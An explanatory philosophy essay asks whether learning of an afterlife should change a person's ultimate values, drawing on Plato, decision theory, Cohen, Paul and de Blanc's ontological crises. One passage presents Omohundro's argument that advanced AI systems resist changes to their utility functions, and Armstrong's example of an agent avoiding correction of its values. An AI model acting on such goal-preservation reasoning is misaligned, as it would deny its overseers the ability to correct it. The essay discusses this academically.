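# Should learning of an afterlife change a person's values? Survival, personal identity and the stability of values

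## The question and the terms it needs

A personal afterlife is the continued conscious existence of an individual after the death of the body. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether anyone has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Afterlife* recounts that Plato held that the soul outlives the body and that a philosopher has reason to welcome death, while the Stoic Epictetus held that a person ceases to exist at death and therefore should not fear it. A separate dispute is about what the answer should mean for the living. If someone learned, on good evidence, that there is an afterlife, should she change what she ultimately values, or only what she does? And would the one who lives on be her?

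Anna, a hypothetical forty-year-old bookbinder, has never believed in a god or in life after death. Her values are settled: she cares about her two children, her craft, honesty and, with less pride, comfort. She puts the probability of a personal afterlife at 1% until she finds evidence that raises it to 90%. What the evidence consists of does not matter, but it has to be very strong. Her odds have risen from 1:99 to 9:1, so by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the evidence must be 891 times more likely to turn up if there is an afterlife than if there is none.

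Anna can ask whether her plans should change, for example whether to work less, mend an old quarrel or start reading theology. She can ask whether her terminal values, the things she cares about for their own sake, should change. And she can ask whether the survivor, whoever wakes after her death, would be Anna. Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. She might rearrange her whole week because of the news and still value the same things for their own sake. Or she might conclude that the survivor would be somebody else, in which case the news is about a stranger's future and her own death is as final as she always thought. She could easily miss this possibility, because she reached her 90% by thinking "I shall go on" and has not yet asked what would make that true.

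Something a little like this happened to the British philosopher A. J. Ayer, a well-known atheist. In 1988 he choked on a slice of smoked salmon in hospital and his heart stopped for four minutes. He came round with a vivid memory of a painfully bright red light that governed the universe. In *What I Saw When I Was Dead*, Ayer (1988) wrote that the experience had "slightly weakened" his conviction that death would be the end of him, though he still hoped that it would be. Seven weeks later, in *Postscript to a Postmortem*, he wrote that the experience had weakened only his inflexible attitude towards that belief, not the belief itself, since by far the most likely explanation was that his brain had kept working while his heart had stopped. Ayer's beliefs barely changed, whereas Anna's change a lot, but his hope is relevant to her because it shows that how much a person wants an afterlife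 need not depend on how likely she thinks it is. Ayer also mentions the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, who put his own chance of survival at about 50% but had no great desire for it, because he thought this world was nasty and the next was quite possibly nastier.

### Values and desires

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something she values because it leads to something else she values. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives the example of someone who wants to give penicillin to her sister, who has pneumonia. Her wish to give the drug depends wholly on what it will do, and if she expected it to kill her sister, she would fight to keep it away. Her wish for her sister to live does not depend on a further result. Yudkowsky expresses this terminal value with a utility function, a rule that gives each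 possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The outcome in which the sister lives gets 1, and the outcome in which she dies gets 0. If she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, the expected utility (each outcome's number times its probability, added up) is 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it. The penicillin is valuable only because it raises the probability that she lives.

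A terminal value need not override all others. Yudkowsky's sibling would withhold the penicillin if the sister's recovery somehow led to a black hole swallowing the Earth, but would still value her life for its own sake. A person can also value the same thing both for its own sake and for its further benefits, as Tenen notes in *The Journal of Ethics*. Anna's honesty brings customers back to the workshop, but she would probably stay honest even if it did not. We can say only "probably" because people have no ready list of their terminal values, and the usual way to identify one is to ask what one would do if the further benefit disappeared. So if Anna stops caring about something after the news, she may have lost a terminal value, or she may have discovered that it never was one.

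Valuing something is also more than wanting it. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash the opponent in the face with the racquet but sees no value in doing so. On the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, as Kubala (2017) describes it in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, a person who values opera for its own sake believes that opera is good, is prone to feelings that depend on how it fares (such as disappointment at a cancelled performance), experiences those feelings as fitting, and tends to treat facts about opera as reasons for action.

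Kubala disputes that valuing something requires believing it valuable. He imagines Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time but gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. Rafael watches the matches, is frustrated when Spain scores against Germany, and feels no shame about any of this, yet he still says no when asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable. He may be right, and Anna's attachment to comfort could be of the same sort. Scheffler's fuller sense is more useful for her case, though, because it makes most sense to ask whether a value *should* change when the person thinks the thing is good and could be mistaken. The difference between valuing and desiring matters as soon as Anna hears the news. She may find herself wanting to placate any power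 that might be listening while thinking that sort of grovelling worthless, in which case she would have a new desire but not a new value.

Whether evidence could give Anna a new value depends partly on what reason can do. In the view Watson associates with David Hume, people can use reason to work out what is probable and which action best serves the ends they already have, but not to choose those ends. In the view he takes from Plato, people use reason to judge what is good and how good it is, and these judgments move them to act. Reasoning alone from a fact about death might therefore show Anna that she values the wrong things if Plato's view is correct, but it cannot if Hume's is.

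### The same person, in two senses

Anna points to a girl of seven in an old class photograph and says "that's me". She is claiming numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing at two times, however much it has changed. Her claim can still be true even though the girl had different opinions and friends and had never bound a book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Personal Identity*, which gives the photograph example, distinguishes numerical identity from another sense of "identity", the characteristics that make someone "the person I am". Philosophers disagree about whether numerical identity consists in the mind, the body or something else.

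The other notion is practical identity, the character, commitments and values that make someone the person she is. Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, defines it as "a description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living. Most people have a jumble of these descriptions, such as member of a family, adherent of a religion and someone's friend. A psychiatrist acts on one when she keeps a patient's secret because that is what a psychiatrist does. Anna values herself as a mother, a craftswoman and a person who does not lie. Korsgaard writes that to violate the most important of these descriptions is "to be for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead".

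The qualification in her phrase matters a good deal when death is the topic. When people say that an old friend has become "a different person", they assume the friend still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal identity points out that the remark presupposes numerical identity and so cannot deny it. Someone might therefore wake after Anna's death who is numerically Anna but has no interest in her children and no scruple about lying. It is also possible that whoever wakes has all her commitments but is numerically another individual, an excellent copy. Anna has reason to ask both whether the person who wakes would be her and whether that person would share her values.

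### Which afterlife?

The word "afterlife" covers several different things. An immaterial soul might continue without any body. In 1953 the philosopher H. H. Price described what this could be like. Souls would live in a world of something like dream images, including images of their own and other people's bodies, and like-minded souls would share this world by telepathy. Resurrection gives the person a body again, and in the version most popular among people who do not believe in souls, God makes a new body with exactly the characteristics of the old one. In rebirth a new life begins in this world, often with no memory of the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the afterlife, Hindu philosophers give more credence than Buddhist philosophers to an individual who endures through the series of lives. Any of these afterlives may include reward and punishment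 for conduct. They can also be combined. In Plato's *Phaedo*, souls leave the body, face judgment, receive their due and return after long ages. Survival in the memory of one's community, which the ancient Greeks prized, is not a personal afterlife, and neither is what Scheffler calls the collective afterlife, the survival of other people after one's own death.

Anna can work out very little from the bare statement that there is an afterlife. If a soul or a resurrected body carries her memories on, her death need not end her time with her children, because, as Ayer observes, good reason to expect a future life for oneself would be reason for other people to expect one too. If she returns as a baby with no memory of them, her death parts them just as it would have without an afterlife. She could practise her craft in a world with hands and leather, but in Price's world she could bind only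 images of books. Lying would have worse consequences for her than she had thought if conduct decides how the dead fare, but not if everyone fares alike. To know whether an afterlife should comfort her, she would need to know whether Broad's fears were justified.

She also cannot fill in the details by supposing that an afterlife requires a god and that a god would judge her. Ayer calls the belief that an afterlife requires a god a "prevalent fallacy". He argues that someone who has no good reason to think that a god presides over this world has no better reason to think that one presides over the next. Broad and J. E. McTaggart were both atheists, and McTaggart was certain that he would survive his death.

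Anna's 90% is the sum of her probabilities for each kind of afterlife, and her decisions depend on those separate probabilities. Suppose that rebirth without memory accounts for 80 of the 90 percentage points. Ayer held that a claim to have lived before makes no sense unless the person can remember enough of the earlier life, and wrote that "forgetfulness in this context is literally death". If Anna agrees with him, her chance of surviving is only 10%, because anyone reborn without her memories would be someone else.

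Some of what Anna cares about extends into an afterlife without any change in her values. Peter Singer has argued that freeing a village from debt and hunger is worth doing even if nobody is left to benefit in a thousand years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the afterlife finds some wisdom in this, but adds that anyone who cares about the villagers will hope that they also flourish later, and in a next life if they have one. This reply is persuasive about people, since Anna's love for her children was never limited to the years before they die. It is less obvious that her love of bookbinding extends in the same way.

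### The argument in the *Phaedo*

The claim that such news should change a person goes back at least to Plato. In Plato's *Phaedo*, which Harold North Fowler translated in 1914, Socrates spends the last day of his life arguing that the soul is immortal, and then draws a practical conclusion. If it is immortal, he tells his friends, it needs looking after for the whole of time, "not only in respect to this time, which we call life", and neglect now looks terribly dangerous. Were death an escape from everything, it would be a boon to the wicked. Set out in steps, with one that he leaves unspoken, the argument runs:

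1. The soul is immortal.
2. What happens to a person's soul after death happens to that person. (Socrates leaves this unspoken.)
3. The soul takes nothing to the other world except its education and nurture, and these greatly help or harm it from the start of the journey.
4. A soul has no way to escape from evil except by becoming as good and wise as possible.
5. A person should care how she fares over the whole time that she exists.

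Therefore she should make herself as good and wise as she can, beginning now.

Anna's evidence does not quite establish the immortality in premise 1. She has learned that she will probably survive her death, but she could still perish later. Socrates' friend Cebes raised this difficulty when he suggested that a soul might wear out many bodies and still perish with the last. Anna would also be acting on a probability. In Grewal's translation of Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates works out what he stands to lose by believing in an afterlife. If he is right, the belief is a fine one to hold. If nothing awaits the dead, he will at least have spared his companions his lamenting, and his mistake will soon perish with him. This reasoning is sound for someone with a few hours to live, but Anna may have forty years, and a mistake that reshapes all of them would be more serious.

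Premise 2 depends on whether the survivor would be Anna. If an immortal soul could survive without being her, its troubles would give her no more reason for alarm than anyone else's. Whether her plans should change depends on premise 3, a claim about how the next world works. If all the dead fare alike, she need not prepare at all, and if rites matter more than upbringing, she should prepare differently.

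Whether Anna's terminal values should change depends on premises 4 and 5, and much depends on what "evil" means there. Socrates immediately goes on to describe a judgment after death. If the evil is what awaits the guilty there, Anna would become good to protect her own welfare, which she valued already. But Socrates also says that if death ended everything, the wicked would be lucky to be rid of their wickedness, as though wickedness were itself the affliction. On that reading, goodness is worth having for its own sake, and immortality only lengthens the time a bad person has to go without it. In either case, he appeals to something his listeners are supposed to care about before they hear about immortality. The phrase "not only" suggests this, since it implies that the soul needed care during life as well.

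The insurance reading also implies that Anna could have an instrumental reason, drawn entirely from the values she has now, to acquire terminal values that she lacks. Socrates tells his friends to *become* good, and behaving well out of fear would not be enough. A person who becomes good has come to value honesty or justice for its own sake, whatever she first hoped to gain.

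## Why new facts usually change plans and leave ultimate values as they are

Socrates relied on values his friends held before he told them anything about the soul. Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, gives a general reason to expect this. In its standard model, which the penicillin example followed, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Evidence can change the probabilities in this model but not the utility function.

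*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* treats the two kinds of value as different types, much as a programmer distinguishes a number from a piece of text. Yudkowsky assigns utilities to outcomes and expected utilities to actions. He does not list instrumental values separately, because they depend on the agent's beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes and change when those beliefs change.

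Mixing up the types leads to bad arguments. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. When someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must still have valued that choice above the others. This reply describes how she ranked her actions, but the original claim was about which outcomes she wanted. A cynic could make the same mistake about Anna. If kindness has the highest expected utility once she believes in an afterlife, it does not follow that she is kind for the sake of her own reward.

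### Anna's plans

Suppose that Anna has 40 years left to live and that an afterlife, if there is one, lasts 600 years and the survivor would be her. She simply adds up units of good, and a unit counts the same whenever it comes. The units can stand for her children's welfare and well-made books as well as for comfort. Under plan A she produces 10 units a year until she dies and nothing afterwards. Under plan B she produces 7 a year now, because she spends part of her time preparing, and 2 a year after death. If *p* is the probability of the afterlife, the expected totals are:

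- Plan A: 40 × 10 = 400
- Plan B: 40 × 7 + *p* × 600 × 2 = 280 + 1,200*p*

Plan B is better when 1,200*p* is more than 120, which is when *p* is above 0.1. At Anna's original probability of 1%, plan B is worth 292 and she should choose plan A. At 90%, it is worth 1,360 and she should choose plan B. Her choice reverses although she still gives every outcome the same number and adds the numbers up in the same way. A year after death under plan B was already worth 2 units to her before the news, but this hardly mattered because 1,200 units at a probability of 1% add only 12 to the total.

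This could feel to Anna like a conversion. Yudkowsky suspects that the human brain does not clearly separate instrumental values from terminal ones, since "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" both feel like moral beliefs. Anna can check which kind changed by asking what she would do if the evidence turned out to be a forgery and her probability fell back to 1%. If she would return to plan A, the news changed her plans but not her terminal values.

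### Why she would refuse new values

Suppose someone offers Anna a new utility function that counts only the years after death. She also has a plan C, in which she devotes herself entirely to preparation, producing nothing before she dies and 2.1 units a year afterwards.

| Plan | Units a year before death | Units a year after death | Worth by her present values at 1% | Worth by her present values at 90% | Worth by the new function at 90% |
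|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 292 | 1,360 | 1,080 |
| C | 0 | 2.1 | 12.6 | 1,134 | 1,134 |

With the new function she would choose plan C, because 1,134 is more than 1,080. But she has to decide whether to accept the function while she still has her present values, and by those values plan C is worth 226 units less than plan B, so she should refuse. The usual illustration is a story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he foresees that he would then commit murders, which he does not want to happen. He only has to care about the people he would kill to reach this decision, even if he does not value his own peacefulness for its own sake.

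The argument is best known from work on artificial intelligence. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. In an example from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a robot that values playing chess would resist a change that made it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

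An agent of this kind keeps its values because doing so is useful, so it will give them up when that is more useful. *Rational agents have universal drives* mentions a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that accepts partly changed goals to avoid destruction. Anna would be in a similar position if only people who had adopted the new function could have an afterlife. If she refused it, the best she could do would be plan A, worth 400. If she accepted, she would choose plan C, worth 1,134 by her present values, so she should accept. If the afterlife lasted more than about 3,100 years, plan C would beat even plan B by her present values, and she would lose nothing by changing them (an endless afterlife raises problems of its own).

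The argument also does not show that Anna's present values are good. If she had started with the function that counts only years after death, she would have refused to exchange it for her actual values, because the exchange would have led her to choose plan B, a loss of 54 units by the function she started with. The same argument can be made for any utility function that affects what the agent does, including a murderer's.

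An agent that is unsure what it should value has less reason to resist a change in its values. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a hypothetical agent that gives equal probability to two theories, one that values baking cakes and one that values causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which theory is correct and then act on the answer. If it judges its future actions by its current mix of values, one cake scores 0.5 and three deaths score 1.5. Asking is then worth 1 on average, while causing the deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. Armstrong corrects this by judging each possible future by the values that would be correct in that future. The cake then scores 1 and the deaths score 3, so asking is worth 2 on average and the agent asks.

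Anna is probably more like this agent than like the chess robot. She may be only half sure that comfort matters for its own sake, and something she learns about the next life might help settle it. But the way she weighs such evidence has to stay fixed. Armstrong adds a requirement he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which the agent's present probability that a value is correct must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, whatever it does. If Anna is 50% sure that comfort matters for its own sake and thinks she is equally likely to be told that it does or that it doesn't, she meets the requirement. If she is certain she will be told that it doesn't, and trusts the answer, she should already have stopped valuing comfort for its own sake. Without a rule like this, she would have a motive to avoid the question or rig the answer.

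People disagree about whether a change of values is a loss. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has said that human values have always evolved, will keep evolving along with technology, and are fairly robust. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is acceptable, though not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours as ours differ from our ancestors'. He thinks that setting up a world government soon to prevent this would be a worse risk. Vladimir Nesov calls this attitude "value deathism". People who think death is unavoidable often persuade themselves that it is good, and Nesov thinks people do the same with changing values. But a change can be bad even if we can't prevent it. If later agents have other values, the future will be worse by our values than it could have been, and a gradual change can do as much damage as a sudden one.

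Nesov is right to keep the two claims apart, but the distinction weakens Hanson's argument less, because Hanson grants that the change is not ideal and objects mainly to what it would take to stop it. Their dispute is about descendants, but a person who lives another 600 years could end up with values as different from her present ones as a distant descendant's would be. Whether Anna should regret that depends on what she values now. If she wants her books admired for ever, she could lose something. If she also wants to become wiser, and accepts that wisdom might change her mind about books, some of the change would be what she wanted.

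### Cohen on facts and principles

The expected-utility model assumes a fixed utility function, so it cannot prove that people's ultimate values are independent of the facts. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for a similar conclusion about moral principles without using the model. A principle, for Cohen, is a general directive about what people ought to do, and a fact is any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. His 2003 article "Facts and Principles" has three premises, which Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out:

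1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation involves a more ultimate principle, which a person would still accept if she stopped believing the fact.
3. If that principle depends on a fact too, we can ask for a further explanation, but the series comes to an end.

Every principle that depends on a fact therefore rests on a principle that does not. Ronzoni and Valentini go through Cohen's own example in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*. Someone thinks we should keep our promises because people can safely pursue their projects only when others keep promises to them. This fact matters to her because she thinks we ought to help people pursue their projects. She may think so because people need projects to be happy, which matters to her because she thinks we should promote people's happiness. She may hold this last principle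 without basing it on any further fact.

Anna's principle that she should not put off spending time with her children might work in the same way. She holds it because she thinks that death will part her from them for good, and that people should not waste chances they will never have again. Her evidence of an afterlife makes the permanent parting doubtful and so weakens the principle about not waiting. It gives her no reason to doubt the more general principle about lost chances, which she would accept even if she were certain of seeing her children again.

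Cohen defends the third premise by saying that few people will believe in an infinite series of principles, and that someone who had to go on giving reasons forever would not know why she held her principles. He restricts his thesis to people who clearly grasp what their principles are and why they hold them. The restriction matters for Anna, who has no complete list of her terminal values. If she is clear about her principles, Cohen's argument implies that they rest on something that does not depend on facts, but it does not show that the things she now calls ultimate are the most basic. She may have thought of her craft as ultimate when what she really cared about was leaving something behind.

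Anna could find this out because of the news. In a discussion of Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, the philosopher Tom Hurka pointed out that explaining something and discovering it can run in opposite directions. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people discovered the law of gravity by watching objects fall. In the same way, Anna may learn what her principles were from her reaction to a fact, even if that fact doesn't help make them correct. Mandle was not persuaded that explaining why a principle is true differs from justifying belief in it, but the gravity example supports Hurka and leaves room for Anna's discovery.

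Cohen's thesis also affects what Anna should have thought before the news. Johannsen points out in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* that nobody can defend a fundamental principle by calling a counter-example unrealistic. If a critic objects that utilitarianism would approve of slavery if slavery maximised happiness, no evidence about what will happen can answer her, though evidence that utilitarianism will never require slavery would answer someone who only feared that it might some day. When Anna thought an afterlife had a 1% probability, it was a hypothetical case of this kind for her. If her ultimate principles have absurd implications for people who survive death, they were already defective before the news.

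The philosopher John Rawls, Cohen's main target, thought that even first principles of justice depend on facts. Rawls was a constructivist: he held that principles of justice are sound if a suitable procedure would produce them. In his procedure, imaginary representatives choose principles knowing general facts about human nature and society, but not whom they represent. He wrote that a conception of justice must be justified by "the conditions of our life as we know ..." (quoted in Kofman's *How Insensitive*, 2012). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024), Rawls denied that first principles are true in all possible worlds.

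The shortness of life is plausibly one of these conditions. Cohen himself found it "bewildering" to say which principles we would affirm for adults like us who lived for only 24 hours, and Mandle takes this as a sign that our most secure moral judgments depend on facts. Anna learns that life is much longer than it seemed. Representatives who knew that everyone had centuries to live might allow society to ask for much larger sacrifices in the first eighty years.

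Cohen can reply that Rawls is then committed to a conditional principle, such as "if lives are short, limit the sacrifices", which holds however long people live. Kofman objects that such a principle may be trivial. "We should help people pursue their projects" is more general than the rule about promises, so it explains why promises matter. "If these are the facts, keep promises" only restates that the facts support the rule.

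This objection is also a problem for the expected-utility model. Armstrong notes that any agent that makes decisions can be modelled as maximising some utility function, perhaps a very complicated one. Suppose that Anna loses all interest in honesty when she hears the news. We could say that she always had a fixed utility function that gave weight to honesty only if there was no afterlife. Her ultimate values would then have stayed the same, but only because we had described them in a way that rules out change. Kofman's point about generality suggests a better test. If she used to be honest only because she wanted people to remember her well, and the news has made their memory less important, a more general value explains the change. If nothing explains it except the news itself, it is more accurate to say that she has stopped valuing honesty.

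Constructivists can also accept Cohen's conclusion. Ronzoni and Valentini argue that the last principle in the series might be a methodological one about how to choose principles, such as that a theory should not assume more than we can plausibly claim to know. Bertram suggests that Rawlsians could accept that the most basic principles are fact-free and still regard Rawls's procedure as the best way to find them. If Ronzoni and Valentini are right, much less has to stay the same after Anna's news than the model implies. She might keep only her way of working out what to value, and reach different values with it.

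### When an experience changes the standard

Anna's calculation needs a number for each year after death, and it is not obvious where she could get one. Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it and love it, but they tell her that no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that she cannot choose rationally by comparing how the two lives would feel, because she cannot know how life as a vampire would feel. She also cannot simply rely on her friends, because their preferences are now those of vampires. In a talk on the same theme, Paul says that the utility of tasting durian, a pungent fruit, is in a certain sense not defined for someone who has never tasted it.

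Anna can sometimes choose between plans without knowing exactly how much a year after death is worth. At 90%, plan B beats plan A if such a year is worth more than about 0.22 units, far below the 2 she assumed. But if Broad was right to fear that the next world is nastier than this one, a year there could have negative value. Reports from contented dead people would help her only a little, for the same reason that the vampires' reports help only a little. If her utility function has no number for such a life, she may have to supply one when she learns of it, which is more than a change of plan even if it overturns none of her existing values.

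A harder problem arises when an experience changes the standard by which a person judges it. Paul (2021), in *The Paradox of Empathy*, calls this danger "mental corruption" and illustrates it with a changed version of the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. In Homer, the song deranges Ulysses only for a while, but in Paul's version it changes its hearers permanently. They say that it put them in touch with a deep truth, while people who have not heard it think that the hearers have lost their judgment. Ulysses cannot find out who is right by imagining the song accurately, because that would change him in the same way.

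Paul uses this to explain a standoff over religion. A believer urges a sceptic to worship, read Scripture and try to see things as a believer does, saying that he will otherwise miss the evidence. The sceptic refuses because he fears becoming someone who counts as evidence things he now thinks are not evidence, though he does not fear evidence that would convince him by his present standards. Paul regards this aversion as rational, although it conflicts with the open-mindedness that a commitment to truth requires.

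How Anna reached her 90% probability therefore matters more for her values than it did for her plans. If she read reliable records, she could revise her probability and keep her standards. If she had a vision, it might have both raised the probability and changed what she cares about, so she could not use her new certainty as an independent check on her new values. By the argument about Gandhi's pill, she should avoid any such experience that would lead her to choose worse by her present values. That is good advice about the pill, but following it would also keep her from an experience that correctly showed her that her present values were mistaken. Armstrong's rule helps only if she can say beforehand which experiences count as learning, which Ulysses cannot do for the Sirens' song.

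Paul proposes making such choices by deciding whether one wants to discover who one will become. The decision then depends on a preference Anna has now, and if she has no such curiosity, the proposal gives her no reason to listen. She may have more evidence than Ulysses, though, because in Paul's story, by stipulation, nobody can settle the matter independently. Anna can look at people who have had such visions and judge them by standards they still share with her. If they have lost interest in comfort but remain honest, reason well and love their children, she has less to fear than if they now neglect their children and consider this wise.

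## When the news shows that a value rested on a mistaken picture of death

The news changed the probabilities in Anna's calculations but not the list of outcomes. Some of her values may not carry over so easily, because they concern something that exists only in her old picture of the world. Suppose Anna gives blood because she wants to prevent people from ceasing to exist. If everyone survives death, nobody ceases to exist whether she gives blood or not. This part of her utility function now assigns the same number to every outcome, so it can't help her choose.

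Anna would probably keep giving blood and notice that "ceasing to exist" had covered several losses. In her old picture, people who died stopped existing, lost the rest of their years on earth and left their families for good. These losses always came together, so she never had to ask which of them she minded. In the new picture, a person can suffer some of them without the others, and her old values don't determine how much each one matters.

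In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the AI researcher Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology here is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

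An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own perceptions, which it will have in any ontology. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and a signal that the world has changed is only a proxy. Anna would reject it for a similar reason, because she wants her children to be well and would not settle for a lasting impression that they were.

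### De Blanc's method

De Blanc proposes a way to translate a utility function from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of states, which the agent cannot see directly. For each action, a table gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Another table gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has the same possible actions and observations in both models.

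The method looks for a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones. A new state need not match a single old state, and φ can divide it between several by giving each a probability. De Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. The two maps are good if each model can do the other's work. To test this, take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also lead the agent to expect similar observations. De Blanc chooses the pair of maps that makes the total error as small as possible:

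Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new tables for the effects of action *x*, and A₀ and A₁ are the old and new tables of observations. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they are the same. (The terms here follow De Blanc's explanation in words. His displayed formula has an extra factor in each observation term that does not fit the sizes of the tables.) Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

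He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. A computer search from random starting points found several maps that no small adjustment would improve, and the best after ten runs was this:

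| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

So the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. If the old second and third squares had been worth 2 and 4, the new middle square would have been worth about 3.

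De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It doesn't cover an agent that acquires new senses, and he leaves open how people reinterpret their own values. He suggests that an agent might assign probabilities to many ontologies and have a translated utility function for each. Anna needs something like this, because she still gives a 10% probability to her old picture of death.

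Anna faces a more serious difficulty. Suppose her old model of her friend Tom has two states, "alive" and "gone". Each year there is a small chance that he goes from "alive" to "gone", he never comes back, and she sees him only while he is alive. Her new model replaces "gone" with "living elsewhere". If the dead never return or send word, the probabilities and observations stay the same. The best map then matches "living elsewhere" with "gone" with zero error, so Tom in paradise gets the utility that Anna used to assign to Tom not existing.

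This follows because de Blanc requires a map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states, and to match the states exactly when the structures are the same. That is sensible for squares in a corridor, but Anna may care about the very difference between "gone" and "living elsewhere". If she expects to meet Tom again after her own death, the models no longer have the same structure, and "living elsewhere" is more like the state of a friend who has emigrated without leaving an address. So the method can make the value of Tom's survival depend on whether Anna will ever learn of it, although de Blanc rejected goals that depend only on perceptions.

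### Do genuine values always translate?

One might think that a genuine value always survives a change in belief like this. Many people who stopped believing in immortal souls, and came to see human beings as collections of atoms, went on valuing human beings. Perhaps they had valued human beings as they really are all along, and had only described them badly. Someone who loses her faith in God might likewise discover that she had valued a sense of purpose, and look for it elsewhere. Even if she valued God himself, her values need not have changed, just as a collector who is disappointed to learn that a lost manuscript never existed would still treasure it if it existed.

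The comparison with the manuscript is not entirely fair to the believer. The collector has other manuscripts, whereas the believer may have thought that everything else was good only because God willed it. One can answer that her ultimate value was then obedience to God, and that the others depended on it, but that ultimate value now requires nothing of her. *Science-informed normativity*, an essay on how values change as people's concepts improve, gives the example of someone who no longer thinks "soul" is a meaningful concept but still values people's souls. Most people would call that irrational. According to *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), some utility functions do not correspond in any coherent way to the physical world.

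The history of belief in souls is also weaker evidence than it looks. The change took generations, so people with new values may have replaced people with old ones. A medieval priest who wanted above all to save souls might not have accepted a modern doctor's concern for health as a version of the same value. Anyone who says a value was never genuine because it disappeared is again ruling out change by definition.

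*Science-informed normativity* addresses the more useful question of how far different reasonable translations of people's values agree. In one example, a man who cares only about his own pleasure comes to believe that being the same person is a matter of degree. He may start to care about people who are partly him, which brings his values closer to those of someone who cares about everyone's pleasure. In another example, two people both make sacrifices to avoid coercing others, so they start with nearly the same value. They then come to think of themselves as made up of parts with different aims. One decides that her conscience is also being coercive when it uses guilt to control the rest of her, and the other disagrees.

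The news about death could have either effect. Two blood donors who both wanted to stop people from ceasing to exist might respond to it differently. One concludes that she cared about existence and stops giving blood, while the other concludes that she cared about the years people spend with their families and carries on. Neither necessarily misunderstood her earlier values, because nothing had required her to choose between the two. Anna may therefore be partly deciding what to value when she thinks she is discovering what she already valued.

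### Is killing less wrong if death leads to a good life?

Most people think that killing is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victim. It also hurts the victim's family and may brutalise the killer, but Burkhardt (2019), in *Epicureanism and the Wrongness of Killing*, says that these effects do not seem to be the central reason to condemn it. *Why Abortion is Immoral* argues that the central reason is that the victim loses a valuable future. This explains well why killing people is worse than stealing from them. But Anna's news threatens this kind of explanation most directly, because if there is a good afterlife, the victim still has a valuable future.

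Cushing argues in *Heaven and Homicide* that if everyone goes to heaven, and every moment there is much better than any moment here, then killing people benefits them. Supposing that God sends some people to hell doesn't remove the problem. If babies who die before they can sin go to heaven, killing a baby ensures that it avoids hell, the worst fate there is. Cushing finds this conclusion abhorrent and presents it as a problem for belief in heaven. He ends by suggesting that if there were a heaven, we would not be here in the first place.

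The argument assumes that people who die early benefit more from heaven. Cyr (2016) makes the same assumption in *A puzzle about death's badness*, which asks how death can be bad for someone bound for paradise. Cyr imagines a woman who dies at 25 and enters paradise, but who would otherwise have married happily at 30 and died at 80. She may never be able to marry in paradise, so her early death deprives her of something good. But each moment in paradise is better for her than any moment outside it, so Cyr concludes that she is better off overall if she dies at 25.

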